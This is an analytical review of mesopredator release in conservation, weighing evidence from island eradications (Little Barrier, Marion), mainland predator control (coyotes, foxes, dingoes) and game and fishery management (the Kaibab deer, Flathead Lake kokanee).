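The jump to 59% after the poisoning is strong evidence that rats were causing most of the failures, so *a* was large. The evidence that cats had kept rat numbers down, which is what *c* measures, is weaker. Imber and colleagues relied on an older study of the cats' diet, which found they ate mainly petrels in summer but mainly rats in August, when the petrels were away. By killing rats through the winter, cats could have left fewer to raid nests in spring.

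Other details fit mesopredator release less well. Breeding success was still 31% in 1981/82, after the last cat had died, although rats can multiply within a year. It had also fallen in the early 1970s while cats were increasing, the opposite of what the theory predicts, though Imber and colleagues could attribute that to cats killing parents and a poor season for food at sea. Once cats stopped killing young petrels, more inexperienced birds would have taken up burrows, and they may have bred less successfully. Mesopredator release is still the most likely explanation for most of the decline, but it is inferred from nests rather than rat counts.

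### Why altitude mattered

Rayner's team found that breeding success on the lower slopes hardly changed when the rats disappeared. Imber and colleagues had seen the same contrast between the lower and upper slopes while the rats were still there. In the 2002/03 season, 68% of 22 burrows at 60 metres produced a chick, while high on the island only five chicks were alive in 55 burrows by early March.

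Rayner's team called the small effect of rats at low altitude puzzling. They suggested that rats on the lower slopes had a wider choice of food, and so less need to eat petrels.

Whenua Hou, a smaller island at the other end of New Zealand, offers some support. Rats lived there until 1998, and Imber and colleagues compared burrows near the coast with others at an altitude of about 250 metres. After the rats had gone, breeding success near the coast rose only from 66% to 72%, a difference that could be due to chance. Higher up, it rose from 32% to 77%. While rats were present, breeding success in the upper burrows averaged 7% in El Niño years and 52% in other years. Imber and colleagues suspected that El Niño weather reduced the rats' supply of plant food, so they ate more meat. However, they found no such link on Little Barrier. The low site on Little Barrier was also small, isolated and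 studied for only one season.

If the food explanation is right, *a* depends on the site as well as the rats. The same rats can be nearly harmless on one slope and disastrous a few hundred metres higher, so an average for the whole island could mislead managers. On Little Barrier, most Cook's petrels nest above 350 metres, where the rats did most harm.

### Cats kill adults as well

Russell, Lecomte and colleagues (2009), in *Intraguild predation and mesopredator release effect on long-lived prey*, objected that the earlier models treated all birds alike. Courchamp and Fan had in effect modelled a small forest bird that breeds fast and dies young. Most birds on remote islands are seabirds, which live for decades and raise at most one chick a year. Rats generally take only the eggs and chicks of a medium-sized petrel, whereas cats also take the adults. A pair that loses its chick can try again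 the next year, but an adult that is killed may lose fifteen more breeding seasons. The growth of such a population therefore depends much more on adult survival than on the number of chicks raised.

Their model divides the birds into chicks (*F*), five yearly classes of young birds at sea, where no cat or rat can reach them, and adults (*A*). With the published values put in, the equations for chicks and adults are:

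*dF/dt = 0.45A(1 − A/100,000) − F − 8R × F/(F + V) − 22C × F/(F + A + R + S)*

*dA/dt = 0.8J₅ − 0.07A − 70C × A/(F + A + R + S)*

Each adult contributes up to 0.45 of a chick a year, because a pair is two adults and 90% of pairs breed. The equation subtracts *F* because every chick either dies or goes to sea within the year. *J₅* is the oldest class at sea, and 80% of the young birds survive each year. *V* is the rats' plant food, and *S* is the skinks that cats can eat instead of birds. The other numbers are what one predator would take in a year if it met only that prey: 8 chicks for a rat, and 22 chicks or 70 adults for a cat. A cat that met only rats could take 244 of them. The values come mostly from studies of two petrels, one in Hawaii and one on Réunion in the Indian Ocean. Rats do not appear in the second equation.

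Russell and colleagues first simulated releasing the predators into a healthy bird colony. The birds declined for about 50 years and then levelled off when only rats were present, but died out within 50 years when cats were present, with or without rats. In further runs, cat control began 40 years after the cats arrived. Removing 20% of the cats each year did not save the birds. The model's cat population can grow by 25% a year, so for a given food supply, this level of culling still leaves a fifth as many cats as there would be without it. Removing 80% a year effectively eradicated the cats within five years, and the birds recovered, but took about 500 years to reach a stable number.

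The rats increased sharply only when they had ten times as much plant food, because otherwise hunger rather than cats limited their numbers. Even then they barely slowed the recovery, because each rat ate much less meat. With 10,000 chicks, no cats, and as many rats as the food can support, the equations give about 1,600 rats when plant food is scarce, and these eat 12% of the chicks in a year. When plant food is plentiful, there are about 4,600 rats, but together they eat only 4%.

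This result depends heavily on how many chicks a rat could take in a year. Dumont, Russell and colleagues (2010), in *Conservation of Endangered Endemic Seabirds Within a Multi-Predator Context*, analysed a very similar model. They found that birds can persist alongside uncontrolled rats if an average adult leaves more than 1 + *x/y* replacements in its lifetime, where *x* is the number of chicks a rat could take in a year and *y* is the amount of other food. The 2009 values give 1.39 replacements against a threshold of 1 + 8/300, or 1.03, so the birds persist. They would die out if a rat could take more than about 117 chicks a year instead of 8. Russell and colleagues tested changes of only 10% in their values, far too little to reach that point.

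Rats at high elevations on Little Barrier Island were far more destructive than the rats in the model. The point about adult survival still holds there, but the forecast that birds recover when only the cats are removed may not.

Field studies elsewhere give the forecast some support. Russell and colleagues cite research on a forested tropical island where more adult seabirds survived after the cats were gone, despite the rats. Seabirds also did better overall on Ascension Island and Wake Atoll with rats still present, but those two cases are less clear because staff had been killing rats during the cat eradications.

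### Did Little Barrier's petrels lose overall?

Russell and colleagues pointed out that Rayner's team had no data on adult survival, so nobody could tell from the team's results whether removing the cats had made the population grow or shrink. A population can grow even when breeding success collapses, if enough additional adults survive. The NZ Herald's report that the eradication had "backfired" therefore went beyond the evidence.

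Imber and colleagues' records of cat kills allow a rough comparison. They include 156 dead petrels counted along 8 km of track in the 1975/76 season, which implies about 975 along the island's roughly 50 km of track. In the study area, there were four bodies off the track for every one on it, so the estimated total is nearly 5,000. Most were probably birds that had not yet started breeding and attracted cats by calling for mates from the ground.

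The chicks lost to rats count against this gain. A fall from 0.32 to 0.09 chicks per burrow, over some 50,000 burrows, means 11,500 fewer chicks leave the island each year. If 20% of young birds die each year at sea, as in Russell's model, about a third of those chicks would have lived to the age of five. The island therefore loses roughly 3,800 future breeders a year, compared with 5,000 birds saved from cats.

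On these figures, removing the cats helped the petrels slightly. But cats killed unusually many petrels in the mid-1970s, and if 2,500 is a more typical figure, removing the cats harmed them. The estimate of 5,000 is also extrapolated to the whole island from a count along 8 km of track. For this species, *b* and *ac* were probably close, and we can't tell from the data which was larger.

Observers could reach different conclusions partly because the gains and losses appeared at different times. Birds saved from cats could start breeding almost at once, while the loss of chicks to rats would not show until years later, when those chicks were due back from the sea. Imber and colleagues described a slow decline, then a temporary reversal as more young birds joined the colony after the cats had gone, and then too few recruits to replace the adults that died.

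With Russell's death rates, a pair of Cook's petrels needs to raise about 0.43 chicks a year to replace itself, even if cats kill no adults. Pairs in the colony raised 0.32 chicks a year with both predators present and 0.09 with only rats, and they exceeded 0.43 only after both predators were gone. Removing the cats alone therefore changed how fast the population declined, but the decline could end only if the rats were removed too.

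The larger black petrel fared better. Cats had killed up to two-thirds of its chicks as they emerged, and in some years more than a quarter of the adults at the colony. Its breeding success rose from 50% in 1977 to 72% in 1996, when rats were still on the island, and its numbers have since grown from 50–100 pairs to as many as 600. Skinks seem to have declined between the two eradications and then increased after the rats were gone, with trap catches rising about eighteenfold. The cat eradication had opposite effects on different species because each had its own values of *a* and *b*.

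Everyone in the dispute would rather remove both predators, but they disagree about whether to leave the cats until that is possible. On Little Barrier, 24 years passed between removing the cats and removing the rats, partly because some Māori regard the Pacific rat as a treasure. Ngāti Wai, the local iwi (tribe), took a couple of hundred rats to the mainland before the poisoning. If managers had left the cats until 2004, the black petrels might well have disappeared. Russell and colleagues' advice not to delay removing cats is sound for seabirds of that size, provided the agency also plans for the rats. On Christmas Island, where cats and rats both threaten a ground-nesting seabird, managers began removing cats in 2010 and intended to deal with the rats next, according to *Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control*.

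Russell and colleagues did not extend their advice to every bird, and they did not settle what happens to short-lived species. They also noted that rats can kill adult storm petrels, which are very small, and that albatrosses are too large for either predator.

### Marion Island: mice that kill albatrosses

Events on Marion Island, a South African island in the southern Indian Ocean, have undermined the assumption about albatrosses. The smaller predator there is the house mouse. The island's feral cats descended from pets at the weather station, according to Cooper's (2026) note for the Mouse-Free Marion Project. By the 1970s the cats were killing an estimated 450,000 seabirds a year, mostly burrowing petrels. South African teams removed the last cats by 1991.

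In 2003 researchers found the first signs of mice attacking albatross chicks on the island, and mice have since killed adults too. Albatrosses evolved without land mammals and do not defend themselves, so a mouse can feed on a sitting bird night after night until the wounds kill it. A visitor quoted in Distillations magazine described finding a "scalped" bird. Experts think mice could eliminate 18 of the island's 28 bird species, some within 30 years. A third of the world's breeding wandering albatrosses nest there.

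Some ecologists blame the mouse attacks on Marion Island's birds on the loss of the cats, which ate mice as well as birds. Others blame the climate, which has become warmer and drier. This gives mice a longer breeding season, so there are more of them by winter, when they have eaten most of the insects they depend on and turn to birds.

The climate explanation looks stronger. Cats on Marion ate mainly petrels, so they probably did little to limit the mice, and the first recorded attack came more than a decade after the last cat was gone. Mice also kill albatross chicks on Gough Island in the South Atlantic, which had no cats to remove. Removing the cats from Marion can't be ruled out as a contributing cause, because the warming and the absence of cats overlapped for decades, as the loss of the cats and the failure of the virus did on Macquarie. Even if the cats had been limiting the mice,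 keeping the cats would have meant losing several hundred thousand petrels a year.

The Mouse-Free Marion Project plans to drop rodent poison from helicopters over all of Marion Island, which covers 30,000 hectares, more than twice the area of Macquarie. Its operations manager, Keith Springer, wrote the account of Macquarie's eradication. The project first aimed for 2023 and then for 2024, according to *The Mouse-Free Marion Project works towards a baiting operation*, from the Agreement on the Conservation of Albatrosses and Petrels (ACAP), an international treaty.

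By late 2026 the project was still preparing. African BirdLife (2026) reported that mice readily ate the bait in 2025 trials on plots of four to nine hectares. According to a status paper for ACAP, staff planned another trial for March 2026 in the island's barren interior and were still seeking environmental approvals. The Mouse-Free Marion Project's *Quarterly Newsletter Issue 18* (2026) describes a smaller pellet that staff are developing with New Zealand's Department of Conservation, which would make each mouse more likely to come across bait.

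A pledge of US$10 million from a Swiss foundation brought the project to about 60% of its funding target, according to ACAP's *The Mouse-Free Marion Project secures a US$10 million pledge*. The project was still raising money in September 2026. Its next large step is a trial of baiting by helicopter in April and May 2027, and Cooper's *The Mouse-Free Marion Project makes a call for expressions of interest* invites helicopter companies to express interest. The full eradication cannot begin until after the trial.

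## What happens on the mainland when one predator or pest is controlled?

Managers on the mainland rarely remove a predator completely. They shoot or poison some of the coyotes, foxes or dingoes in a district year after year, but others can usually move in from neighbouring areas. On Little Barrier Island, by contrast, no more cats could walk in once staff had killed the last one. Smaller predators on the mainland may still increase, as rats can on islands, or the larger ones may recover before anything else has time to change.

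### Coyotes and cats in San Diego

*Mesopredator release and avifaunal extinctions in a fragmented system* (Crooks and Soulé, 1999) made mesopredator release well known, though the study involved no management. The researchers surveyed 28 patches of scrub around San Diego, California, ranging from 2 to 102 hectares, that housing had cut off from one another. Coyotes had disappeared from some of the patches. In each season of the year, the researchers counted animal tracks for five days at stations 250 metres apart. They also recorded which of eight scrub bird species, such as the California quail and the cactus wren, still lived in each patch.

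Smaller predators (grey foxes, raccoons, skunks, opossums and domestic cats) were more than twice as active in patches that coyotes never visited. Patches with coyotes had more scrub bird species, even after accounting for each patch's size and how long ago housing had isolated it.

Cats were central to the explanation. Coyotes killed a quarter of the radio-collared cats, and 46% of cat owners kept their cats indoors more when they believed coyotes were nearby. Crooks and Soulé estimated from a survey of residents that a patch bordered by 100 homes had about 35 hunting cats around it, which brought home some 525 birds a year. Some scrub bird species had populations of no more than ten in such patches. However, the estimate doesn't show how many scrub birds the cats killed. The researchers identified only 21 of the birds that cats brought home, and although nearly all were native, some native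 species are common in gardens.

Coyotes and scrub birds might also survive in the same patches because those patches are better habitat. Crooks and Soulé had some evidence against this. In 13 patches where coyotes came and went, the smaller predators were more active in the seasons when coyotes were away, and habitat quality is unlikely to change that quickly. However, they measured activity from tracks, which can decline when foxes move around less or owners keep cats indoors, even if no animals die.

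The link from the smaller predators to the birds is the weakest part of the case. In the study's regressions, the presence of coyotes had an effect of −0.349 on the activity of smaller predators. That activity had an effect of −0.199 on bird diversity, but this second effect could be due to chance. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about +0.07, while the overall association between coyotes and bird diversity was +0.464. Track counts are imprecise, which would make the indirect effect look smaller than it is. Even so, the study's measurements leave most of the association between coyotes and birds unexplained.

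### Shooting coyotes in Texas

Scott Henke and Fred Bryant experimentally removed coyotes in western Texas and published the results in 1999. *The Effects of Coyote Removal in Texas*, Carroll's teaching case based on their work, describes four sites of 5,000 hectares each. The researchers removed coyotes from two of the sites and from a 5 km wide border around them, and left the other two alone. They monitored all four for one year beforehand and two years afterwards.

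Gunners in aircraft shot coyotes every three months for two years and reduced their density by about half, according to Henke, Pence and Bryant (2002), whose study of coyote parasites apparently used the same sites. That was enough for badgers, bobcats and grey foxes to increase, according to Ritchie and Johnson's review. The variety of rodents fell, and one species, Ord's kangaroo rat, became dominant.

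The coyote-shooting experiment is much better evidence than the San Diego survey, because the researchers chose where coyotes would decline and had counts from before the shooting began. But it had only two sites with shooting and two without, so one unusual site could distort the result. Rodent diversity also fell on the sites where coyotes stayed, so something besides the shooting was affecting the rodents.

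Removing coyotes does not always increase the number of smaller predators, even when more of their young survive. Ritchie and Johnson describe a study of swift foxes, which are about the size of a cat. More young foxes survived where people had removed coyotes, but fox density stayed about the same because the number of young foxes that moved away also changed.

### Poisoning foxes and counting cats

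Australian agencies poison red foxes over large areas to protect native marsupials, usually with meat baits laced with sodium fluoroacetate, known as 1080. Feral cats eat many of the same marsupials, but they prefer live prey and seldom take the bait. Where people have eliminated dingoes, the fox is the top predator, and poisoning it could allow cat numbers to rise.

Rees, Pascoe and colleagues (2023), in *Mesopredator release among invasive predators*, tested how fox control affects feral cats in the forests of south-west Victoria. In the Glenelg region, they compared three pairs of landscapes, one of each pair with a long history of fox baiting. In the Otway Ranges, they counted cats in baited and unbaited areas before and after baiting began. The Conversation's *Baiting foxes can make feral cats even more brazen* reports that they put out 3,667 cameras over seven years. They checked almost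 1.5 million photographs by hand and identified 160 cats by their coats.

Cat density in the baited landscapes ranged from about the same as in the unbaited ones to 3.7 times as high. The increase was broadly larger where managers had baited for longer and more heavily, and so had reduced foxes further. Nobody had counted the cats at Glenelg before baiting started, which weakens that comparison. The Otway experiment did count cats beforehand, but baiting there was recent and the estimates were very uncertain. Together they are good evidence that fox control can increase cat numbers, but a poor guide to how large the increase will be in a particular forest.

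Recognising individual cats matters because most studies of predators use an index, such as the number of tracks on a sand plot or photographs per camera. An index depends on two things:

*index = number of animals × chance of detecting each one*

If ten cats each have a 30% chance of passing a camera in a week, the camera records three cats on average. If the population doubles but each cat's chance falls to 15%, the camera still records three on average, and the researchers miss the increase. Something like this happened in one of the Victorian regions, where cats moved more and were harder to detect in places with few foxes. Rees and colleagues could estimate density and detection separately because they worked out where each known cat had been.

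Cats may also become more dangerous to some prey without becoming more numerous. In *Mesopredator Management*, Molsher, Newsome and colleagues (2017) reported that where foxes had been reduced, cats used smaller home ranges, ate more carrion and invertebrates, and hunted more in the open. The researchers warned that prey in open habitats might suffer as a result. According to the University of Melbourne's *Victoria's feral cats move in for the kill*, cats in the dry forests of Victoria hunted more at night where managers controlled foxes.

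In the Flinders Ranges of South Australia, cats probably increased for a different reason. Stobo-Wilson, Brandle and colleagues (2020), in *Management of invasive mesopredators in the Flinders Ranges, South Australia*, concluded that removing foxes had let rabbits multiply, and that the extra rabbits supported more cats. They suggest that controlling rabbits might therefore reduce cats more effectively than short campaigns against the cats themselves.

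Fox control has had mixed results for the marsupials it is meant to protect. In the Victorian forests, it strongly helped the long-nosed potoroo, a small relative of the kangaroo, but had no measurable effect on the southern brown bandicoot. The Conversation's article reports that in south-west Australia, some native mammals increased after fox control while seven species crashed. An increase in cats would explain the poor results, but so might drought, fire or disease, and several causes can act at once.

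### Possums, rats, stoats and mice in New Zealand

Four introduced mammals affect one another in New Zealand's forests. Stoats eat rats and mice, while possums compete with rats for food and rats compete with mice. Managers often target possums, which damage trees and prey on birds' nests. If rats increase after managers kill possums, the likely reason is competitor release. If they increase after managers kill stoats, mesopredator release is more likely. When managers kill stoats and possums together, an increase in rats could have either cause.

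In *Unexpected consequences of control* (2011), Ruscoe, Ramsey and colleagues separated the effects of predation and competition with a replicated field experiment. They measured stoats, possums, rats and mice before and after removing particular species. Rats did not measurably increase when stoats were reduced, but they did increase when possums were removed, and mice increased when rats were removed. In these forests, competition limited the smaller animals more than predation did.

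An earlier model by Daniel Tompkins and Clare Veltman, included in Ritchie and Johnson's review, linked fewer stoats to more rats, but the experiment did not show this effect. Other research in the review may explain why. Every few years the beech trees produce a very heavy crop of seed, and rodents multiply as they feed on it. Stoats may slow these outbreaks but do not prevent them.

Killing possums to protect a forest is likely to increase the number of rats, which eat eggs and chicks. Killing the rats as well can put birds at greater risk from stoats. In a New Zealand study from 1992, stoats ate more birds after managers removed the rats that had been part of the stoats' diet. Stoats can kill more birds in this way even if the number of stoats stays the same.

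### The dispute over dingoes

Dingoes are wild dogs that people brought to Australia several thousand years ago, and they are now the largest land predators on the mainland. Farmers poison them to protect calves and sheep. According to Ritchie and Johnson, at least 29 mammal species have disappeared from the mainland since Europeans arrived, mostly because of foxes and cats. If dingoes limit the number of foxes and cats, poisoning dingoes may be adding to the loss of small mammals. Some ecologists want the poisoning to stop for that reason.

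*Lethal control of an apex predator has unintended cascading effects* (Colman, Gordon and colleagues, 2014) compared poisoned and unpoisoned areas at seven forest sites in southern Australia. Areas where people poisoned dingoes had more foxes, kangaroos and wallabies, less undergrowth and fewer small mammals. A statistical model linked the loss of small mammals both to foxes, which eat them, and to kangaroos and wallabies, which reduce the undergrowth that shelters them. *Apex predator suppression is linked to restructuring of ecosystems* reports similar chains of effects in tropical savannah. The campaign group Environment East Gippsland quotes the forest study in *Dog baiting and mammal decline in eucalyptus forests* to argue against trapping and poisoning dingoes.

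Allen (2015), in *Top-predator control-induced trophic cascades*, objected that Colman's team had not shown that poisoning reduced dingo numbers. The team looked for tracks on three nights at each site, never returned, and did not report when baiting last took place. When Allen compared the poisoned and unpoisoned areas, neither the difference in dingoes nor the difference in foxes was statistically significant at the 5% level. Dingoes also eat small mammals, so they may simply be more common where there are more small mammals. The model could not detect this because it did not allow prey to affect dingoes. Allen's objections show that a single visit to each of seven sites can't distinguish between the two explanations, but they don't show that Colman's team was wrong.

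*Intraguild relationships between sympatric predators exposed to lethal control* (Allen, Allen and colleagues, 2013) reports an earlier, much larger experiment, which compared baited and unbaited areas at nine sites on cattle country, mostly for two to five years. On average, the baited areas had about half as many dingo tracks, fewer fox tracks, and about the same number of cat tracks. Goannas, which are large lizards, were the only smaller predators that were more common in a baited area at any site, and this was true at only two of the nine. Allen and colleagues concluded that ordinary baiting does not release foxes or cats, because foxes eat the baits too and dingoes return within weeks or months.

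Johnson, Crowther and colleagues (2014), in *Experiments in no-impact control of dingoes*, replied that the baiting might have had no effect. At two of the sites with the most dingoes, the unbaited area already had more of them before the experiment began. Johnson's team asked for the raw data to check further, but Allen's team refused.

The published averages support part of this criticism. In surveys just before and after baiting, the dingo index fell from 0.267 to 0.112 in baited areas and from 0.549 to 0.364 in unbaited ones. The absolute fall was slightly larger in the unbaited areas, but the proportional fall was larger in the baited ones (58% compared with 34%), which suggests that baiting had some effect. Allen's team tested the absolute change, and Johnson and colleagues had separately complained that such uneven data needed to be transformed before analysis.

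Foxes were also very scarce, with little more than 300 tracks across the nine sites, compared with more than 7,000 dingo tracks. Johnson and colleagues suggested that there was too little prey for foxes to increase, or that enough dingoes had survived to keep them down. They pointed to other evidence that baiting can reduce dingo numbers and that cats or foxes may then increase, including the camera surveys on nine pairs of properties that Brook, Johnson and Ritchie describe in *Effects of predator control on behaviour of an apex predator* (2012).

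The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Both think the baiting in this experiment did not keep dingoes scarce for long. If so, the farmers largely failed to control dingoes, and side effects of controlling them were unlikely to appear. The experiment is useful evidence about ordinary baiting on cattle stations, but it shows little about what happens when dingoes stay scarce.

Castle, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Terrestrial mesopredators did not increase after top-predator removal*, compared predators inside and outside dingo-proof fences at Morven and Tambo in Queensland. At Morven, trappers removed 354 dingoes in the year after the fence was finished, and by the last year of the study the researchers found no dingo tracks inside it. Foxes, cats and goannas did not increase inside the fence relative to outside. At Tambo, dingoes declined more slowly inside the fence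 than outside, so only the Morven site tested what happens when dingoes disappear.

The result is stronger for cats than for foxes. Over four to five years, the sand plots at both sites recorded only 19 fox tracks in about 8,500 plot-nights, and landholders at Morven were still laying baits that kill foxes. A large increase in foxes would have been obvious, but a modest one could have gone unnoticed. Castle and colleagues went further, calling the opposing view a "religious belief" and writing that dingoes do not suppress whole populations of foxes or cats. One fenced site with hardly any foxes is too little evidence for their claim.

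Both sides also rely on indices such as track counts, which Castle and colleagues defend as sensitive and reliable. Nimmo, Watson and colleagues (2015) defend them too, in *Dingoes can help conserve wildlife and our methods can tell*, a reply to critics of the indices used in studies that favour dingoes. A year earlier, Nimmo had co-authored Johnson's paper, which described sand plots as relatively insensitive to changes in cats and goannas. The Victorian fox experiments show why this matters. If removing dingoes changes how cats move, track counts could hide a release or falsely suggest one. A study that identified individual cats before and after a lasting removal of dingoes would be much more convincing than another survey of tracks.

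Averages across a district can hide serious harm to a rare animal. Ritchie and Johnson describe how one of the last two mainland populations of the rufous hare-wallaby died out after people poisoned the local dingoes and a fox moved in, and a single fox may have been enough to cause the loss. *Predator control can have unintended consequences* (2018), which describes an analysis of published Australian studies, reports that controlling dingoes and foxes affects native mammal species differently. Ordinary baiting on cattle stations probably does little to free smaller predators from suppression by dingoes. Where a threatened mammal survives alongside dingoes, however, the possible loss is much larger, so managers have good reason not to rely on the average effect of baiting.

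### Where release is more likely

A smaller predator benefits from control of a larger one only if the larger one stays scarce long enough for the smaller one to respond. In Texas the gunners returned every three months, whereas dingoes can repopulate a baited area from a few kilometres away. The control method also has to spare the smaller predator. Fox baits leave most cats alive, but dingo baits kill foxes, which may be one reason fox control has released cats more clearly than dingo control has released foxes.

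Larger predators vary greatly in how strongly they suppress smaller ones. Lynx caused half the deaths in one population of Swedish foxes, enough to explain a decline of 10% a year. Coyotes caused less than 3% of raccoon deaths in the studies that measured this.

Relative size is a rough guide to which predators kill their rivals. Ritchie and Johnson cite research suggesting that predators most often do so when they are between 2 and 5.4 times as heavy as the rival. Much smaller rivals are hardly worth the effort, while those closer to the predator's size are dangerous. By Castle's figures, a dingo weighs about 2.2 times as much as a fox and 5.2 times as much as a cat, and a fox weighs about 2.3 times as much as a cat. All three pairs fall within the range, so size can't explain why cats responded to the loss of foxes in Victoria but not to the loss of dingoes at Morven.

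Ritchie and Johnson also estimated that smaller predators change about four times as much as the larger predator does, in the opposite direction. This figure comes from only seven studies, which used different units and had widely varying results, so it is a poor basis for forecasting the effect of a particular cull.

Ecologists disagree about whether productive land makes release more likely. In Sweden, the productivity of the land limited fox numbers once wolves and lynx had gone, so foxes could increase more in richer areas. Australian researchers have generally expected the opposite, with dingoes suppressing other predators most strongly in dry country, where predators compete for unreliable prey. Morven and Tambo are both semi-arid and showed no release, which counts against the Australian prediction, although two sites are too few to rule it out.

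The release of a smaller predator is more dangerous to threatened prey when the predator has other food. San Diego's cats were fed at home, so they could keep hunting a bird after it had become rare. Rabbits similarly sustain foxes and cats in much of Australia. But extra food alone can also increase a smaller predator's numbers. Raccoons have spread in parts of North America, probably because they find food in towns, and bringing back a larger predator might do little to reduce their numbers.

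Smaller predators can hide in thick cover, so they may already be numerous before anyone removes the larger one. Having many kinds of predators can also offset the harm to prey. In an African study that Ritchie and Johnson reviewed, removing the large carnivores did not change how successfully birds nested. The mongooses that benefited may have been killing snakes, which also rob nests.

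## What has managing for game and for fish catches done to other species?

Game departments and fisheries manage some species because people want to shoot, catch or eat them. A game department may kill predators or add food to increase the numbers of its favoured animal. A fishery generally leaves fewer fish in the water than there would be without fishing. Killing predators can allow smaller predators to become more numerous, an effect the mainland experiments tested, but it can also allow the game animal to become more numerous, which harms the plants it eats.

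### Deer on the Kaibab Plateau

The Kaibab Plateau is forested high ground in northern Arizona, bordering the Grand Canyon. President Theodore Roosevelt included it in a new game preserve in 1906. He valued its mule deer mainly as game, according to Northern Arizona University's *Predator Control & the Mule Deer Crisis*, and he wanted predators killed to protect the deer. Deer hunting stopped, and by 1923 government hunters and trappers had killed 781 mountain lions, 4,849 coyotes, 554 bobcats and all 30 wolves, according to the count in an essay by Nathaniel Brodie.

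Botzler (2020), in *Kaibab Plateau deer disaster*, recounts the story that generations of students learned. The deer increased from 4,000 in 1906 to 100,000 in 1924 and ate most of their food. About 60% died over the next two winters, which were harsh, and by 1939 fewer than 10,000 were left. Visitors were appalled to see deer starving, and the Forest Service angered people further by reopening hunting in 1924. The novelist Zane Grey and the film director D. W. Griffith were involved in a failed attempt to drive some of the deer across the Grand Canyon.

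Aldo Leopold, a forester who became the best-known American writer on wildlife management, made the Kaibab famous. In 1920 he told a game conference that the job would not be finished until someone caught the last wolf or lion in New Mexico. By 1943 he argued that the loss of predators had made possible the Kaibab irruption, a sudden, very large increase in deer. He and his colleagues had gathered reports from more than 100 ranges used by deer and other hoofed animals. They knew of no irruptions in Mexico and only two in Canada, and both countries still had wolves or mountain lions outside the settled areas. This pattern suggests that predators help prevent irruptions, but the United States, Mexico and Canada also differed in hunting, livestock and climate. Leopold's line that a mountain lives "in mortal fear of its deer" is still quoted, for instance in Nautilus' *What the Deer Are Telling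 Us*, which also gives the peak of 100,000 deer as a fact.

Caughley (1970), in *Eruption of Ungulate Populations, with Emphasis on Himalayan Thar in New Zealand*, called the link between killing predators and the increase in deer "an overstatement of evidence". Nobody knows whether there were ever 100,000 deer. As Botzler explains, estimates of the 1924 peak ranged from 30,000 to 100,000, and none came from a proper survey. The figure of a 60% crash came from one visitor's guess that the herd had fallen from 50,000 to 20,000, and later writers applied the same percentage to 100,000. Only the forest supervisor made estimates year after year. His rose to about 30,000 in 1923 and then stayed the same until 1929, through the years of the supposed crash.

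Even the supervisor's figures imply that the herd grew by about 13% a year for 17 years, so Caughley's objection leaves a large increase to explain. He thought that irruptions usually begin with a change in food or habitat and end when the animals overgraze. On the Kaibab, ranchers had been cutting back their sheep, cattle and horses since 1889, which left more food for deer. The hunting ban would also have helped. Caughley did his fieldwork on thar, a goat-like animal introduced to New Zealand, where its numbers rose and then fell without anyone removing a predator. An irruption can therefore happen for other reasons. But New Zealand had no large predators that could have held thar back, so his study can't show what mountain lions would have done to the Kaibab's deer.

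### Dating the aspens

After criticism from Caughley and others, the Kaibab deer story largely disappeared from textbooks. In *Bringing Back the Kaibab Deer Story*, Binkley, Moore and colleagues (2004) looked for evidence that did not depend on deer counts. The deer browse mostly aspen in summer. If they had overrun the plateau in the 1920s, they would have eaten the young aspens, and few trees of that age would be alive today.

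The team dated the plateau's aspens and published the full results in 2006. They found only about a tenth as many trees from the 1920s as expected, and a second gap from 1953 to 1962, after another surge in deer numbers. Aspens from the 1880s and 1890s were unusually common, which the team linked to the end of regular ground fires. Aspens from 1968 to 1992, a period of widespread logging, were also very common.

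Livestock also eat young aspens, but they are a poor explanation for the gap in the 1920s. Many aspens survived in the 1880s, when ranchers were increasing their herds, and few survived in the 1920s, when ranchers had greatly reduced their herds. The tree ages are therefore good evidence that deer did severe damage.

The aspens are much weaker evidence about why there were so many deer. A missing generation of aspens would look the same whether the deer increased because trappers had killed the mountain lions, because hunters had stopped shooting, or because the sheep had gone. Binkley and colleagues found all their evidence consistent with the classic story, in which predators hold deer down when deer are few and hunger limits them when they are many. But the evidence also fits several causes acting together. Killing the predators probably contributed, but nobody can say how much, because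 all three changes helped deer at about the same time. The effects of the cats and the virus on Macquarie Island are hard to separate for the same reason.

Although the question was still unsettled, the Kaibab forest's managers later gave all predators total protection and tried to restore the range, according to a National Park Service wildlife survey.

### Feeding the salmon of Flathead Lake

Flathead Lake in Montana is one of the largest natural freshwater lakes in the western United States. In 1916, people introduced kokanee, a sockeye salmon that spends its whole life in fresh water. It displaced the native westslope cutthroat trout as anglers' main catch and held that position for much of the twentieth century.

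In 1949 fishery managers put opossum shrimp, which are one to two centimetres long, into Kootenay Lake in British Columbia to feed rainbow trout, but it was the kokanee that grew much faster and larger. Managers then stocked the shrimp in more than 100 lakes in the north-western United States and Canada, mostly to benefit kokanee. Spencer, McClelland and Stanford (1991), in *Shrimp Stocking, Salmon Collapse, and Eagle Displacement*, describe what followed in Montana, where the state's wildlife department stocked three lakes upstream of Flathead Lake between 1968 and 1975. The shrimp drifted downstream and reached it by 1981.

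The plan failed because the two animals feed in the upper water at different times. Kokanee feed by day in the top 30 metres, especially around dawn and dusk. Opossum shrimp spend the day deeper, on or near the bottom, and swim up at night to eat zooplankton, the tiny drifting animals that kokanee also eat. By the time the shrimp are within reach, it is too dark for the kokanee to hunt them effectively. The shrimp could therefore eat the kokanee's food every night with little risk of being eaten by them.

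Both species prefer cladocerans (water fleas), which swim slowly and are easy to catch. After the shrimp arrived, the average density of cladocerans in Flathead Lake fell from 2.8 per litre to 0.35, and two of the four main species were absent from the samples for several years.

Kootenay Lake had been a misleading test because currents there swept the shrimp out of deep water into a shallow bay, where they had nowhere to hide in daylight. The paper that Spencer and colleagues cite for this explanation was published in 1972, three years before the department stocked the last of the three Montana lakes. Even Kootenay's kokanee declined in the 1970s, apparently because of a new dam and a fall in nutrients.

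The kokanee population at Flathead collapsed very quickly. Most of the fish spawned in McDonald Creek, a four-kilometre stream in Glacier National Park, where bald eagles gathered each autumn to eat them.

| McDonald Creek and Flathead Lake | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Peak count of spawning kokanee | 26,000–118,000 (1979–1985) | 330 (1987), 50 (1989) |
| Kokanee caught by anglers in a year | Often more than 100,000 (to 1985) | Fewer than 6,000 (1987), none reported (1988 and 1989) |
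| Peak count of bald eagles | 639 (1981) | 25 (1989) |
| Visits to the eagle-viewing area | 46,500 (1983) | Fewer than 1,000 (1989) |

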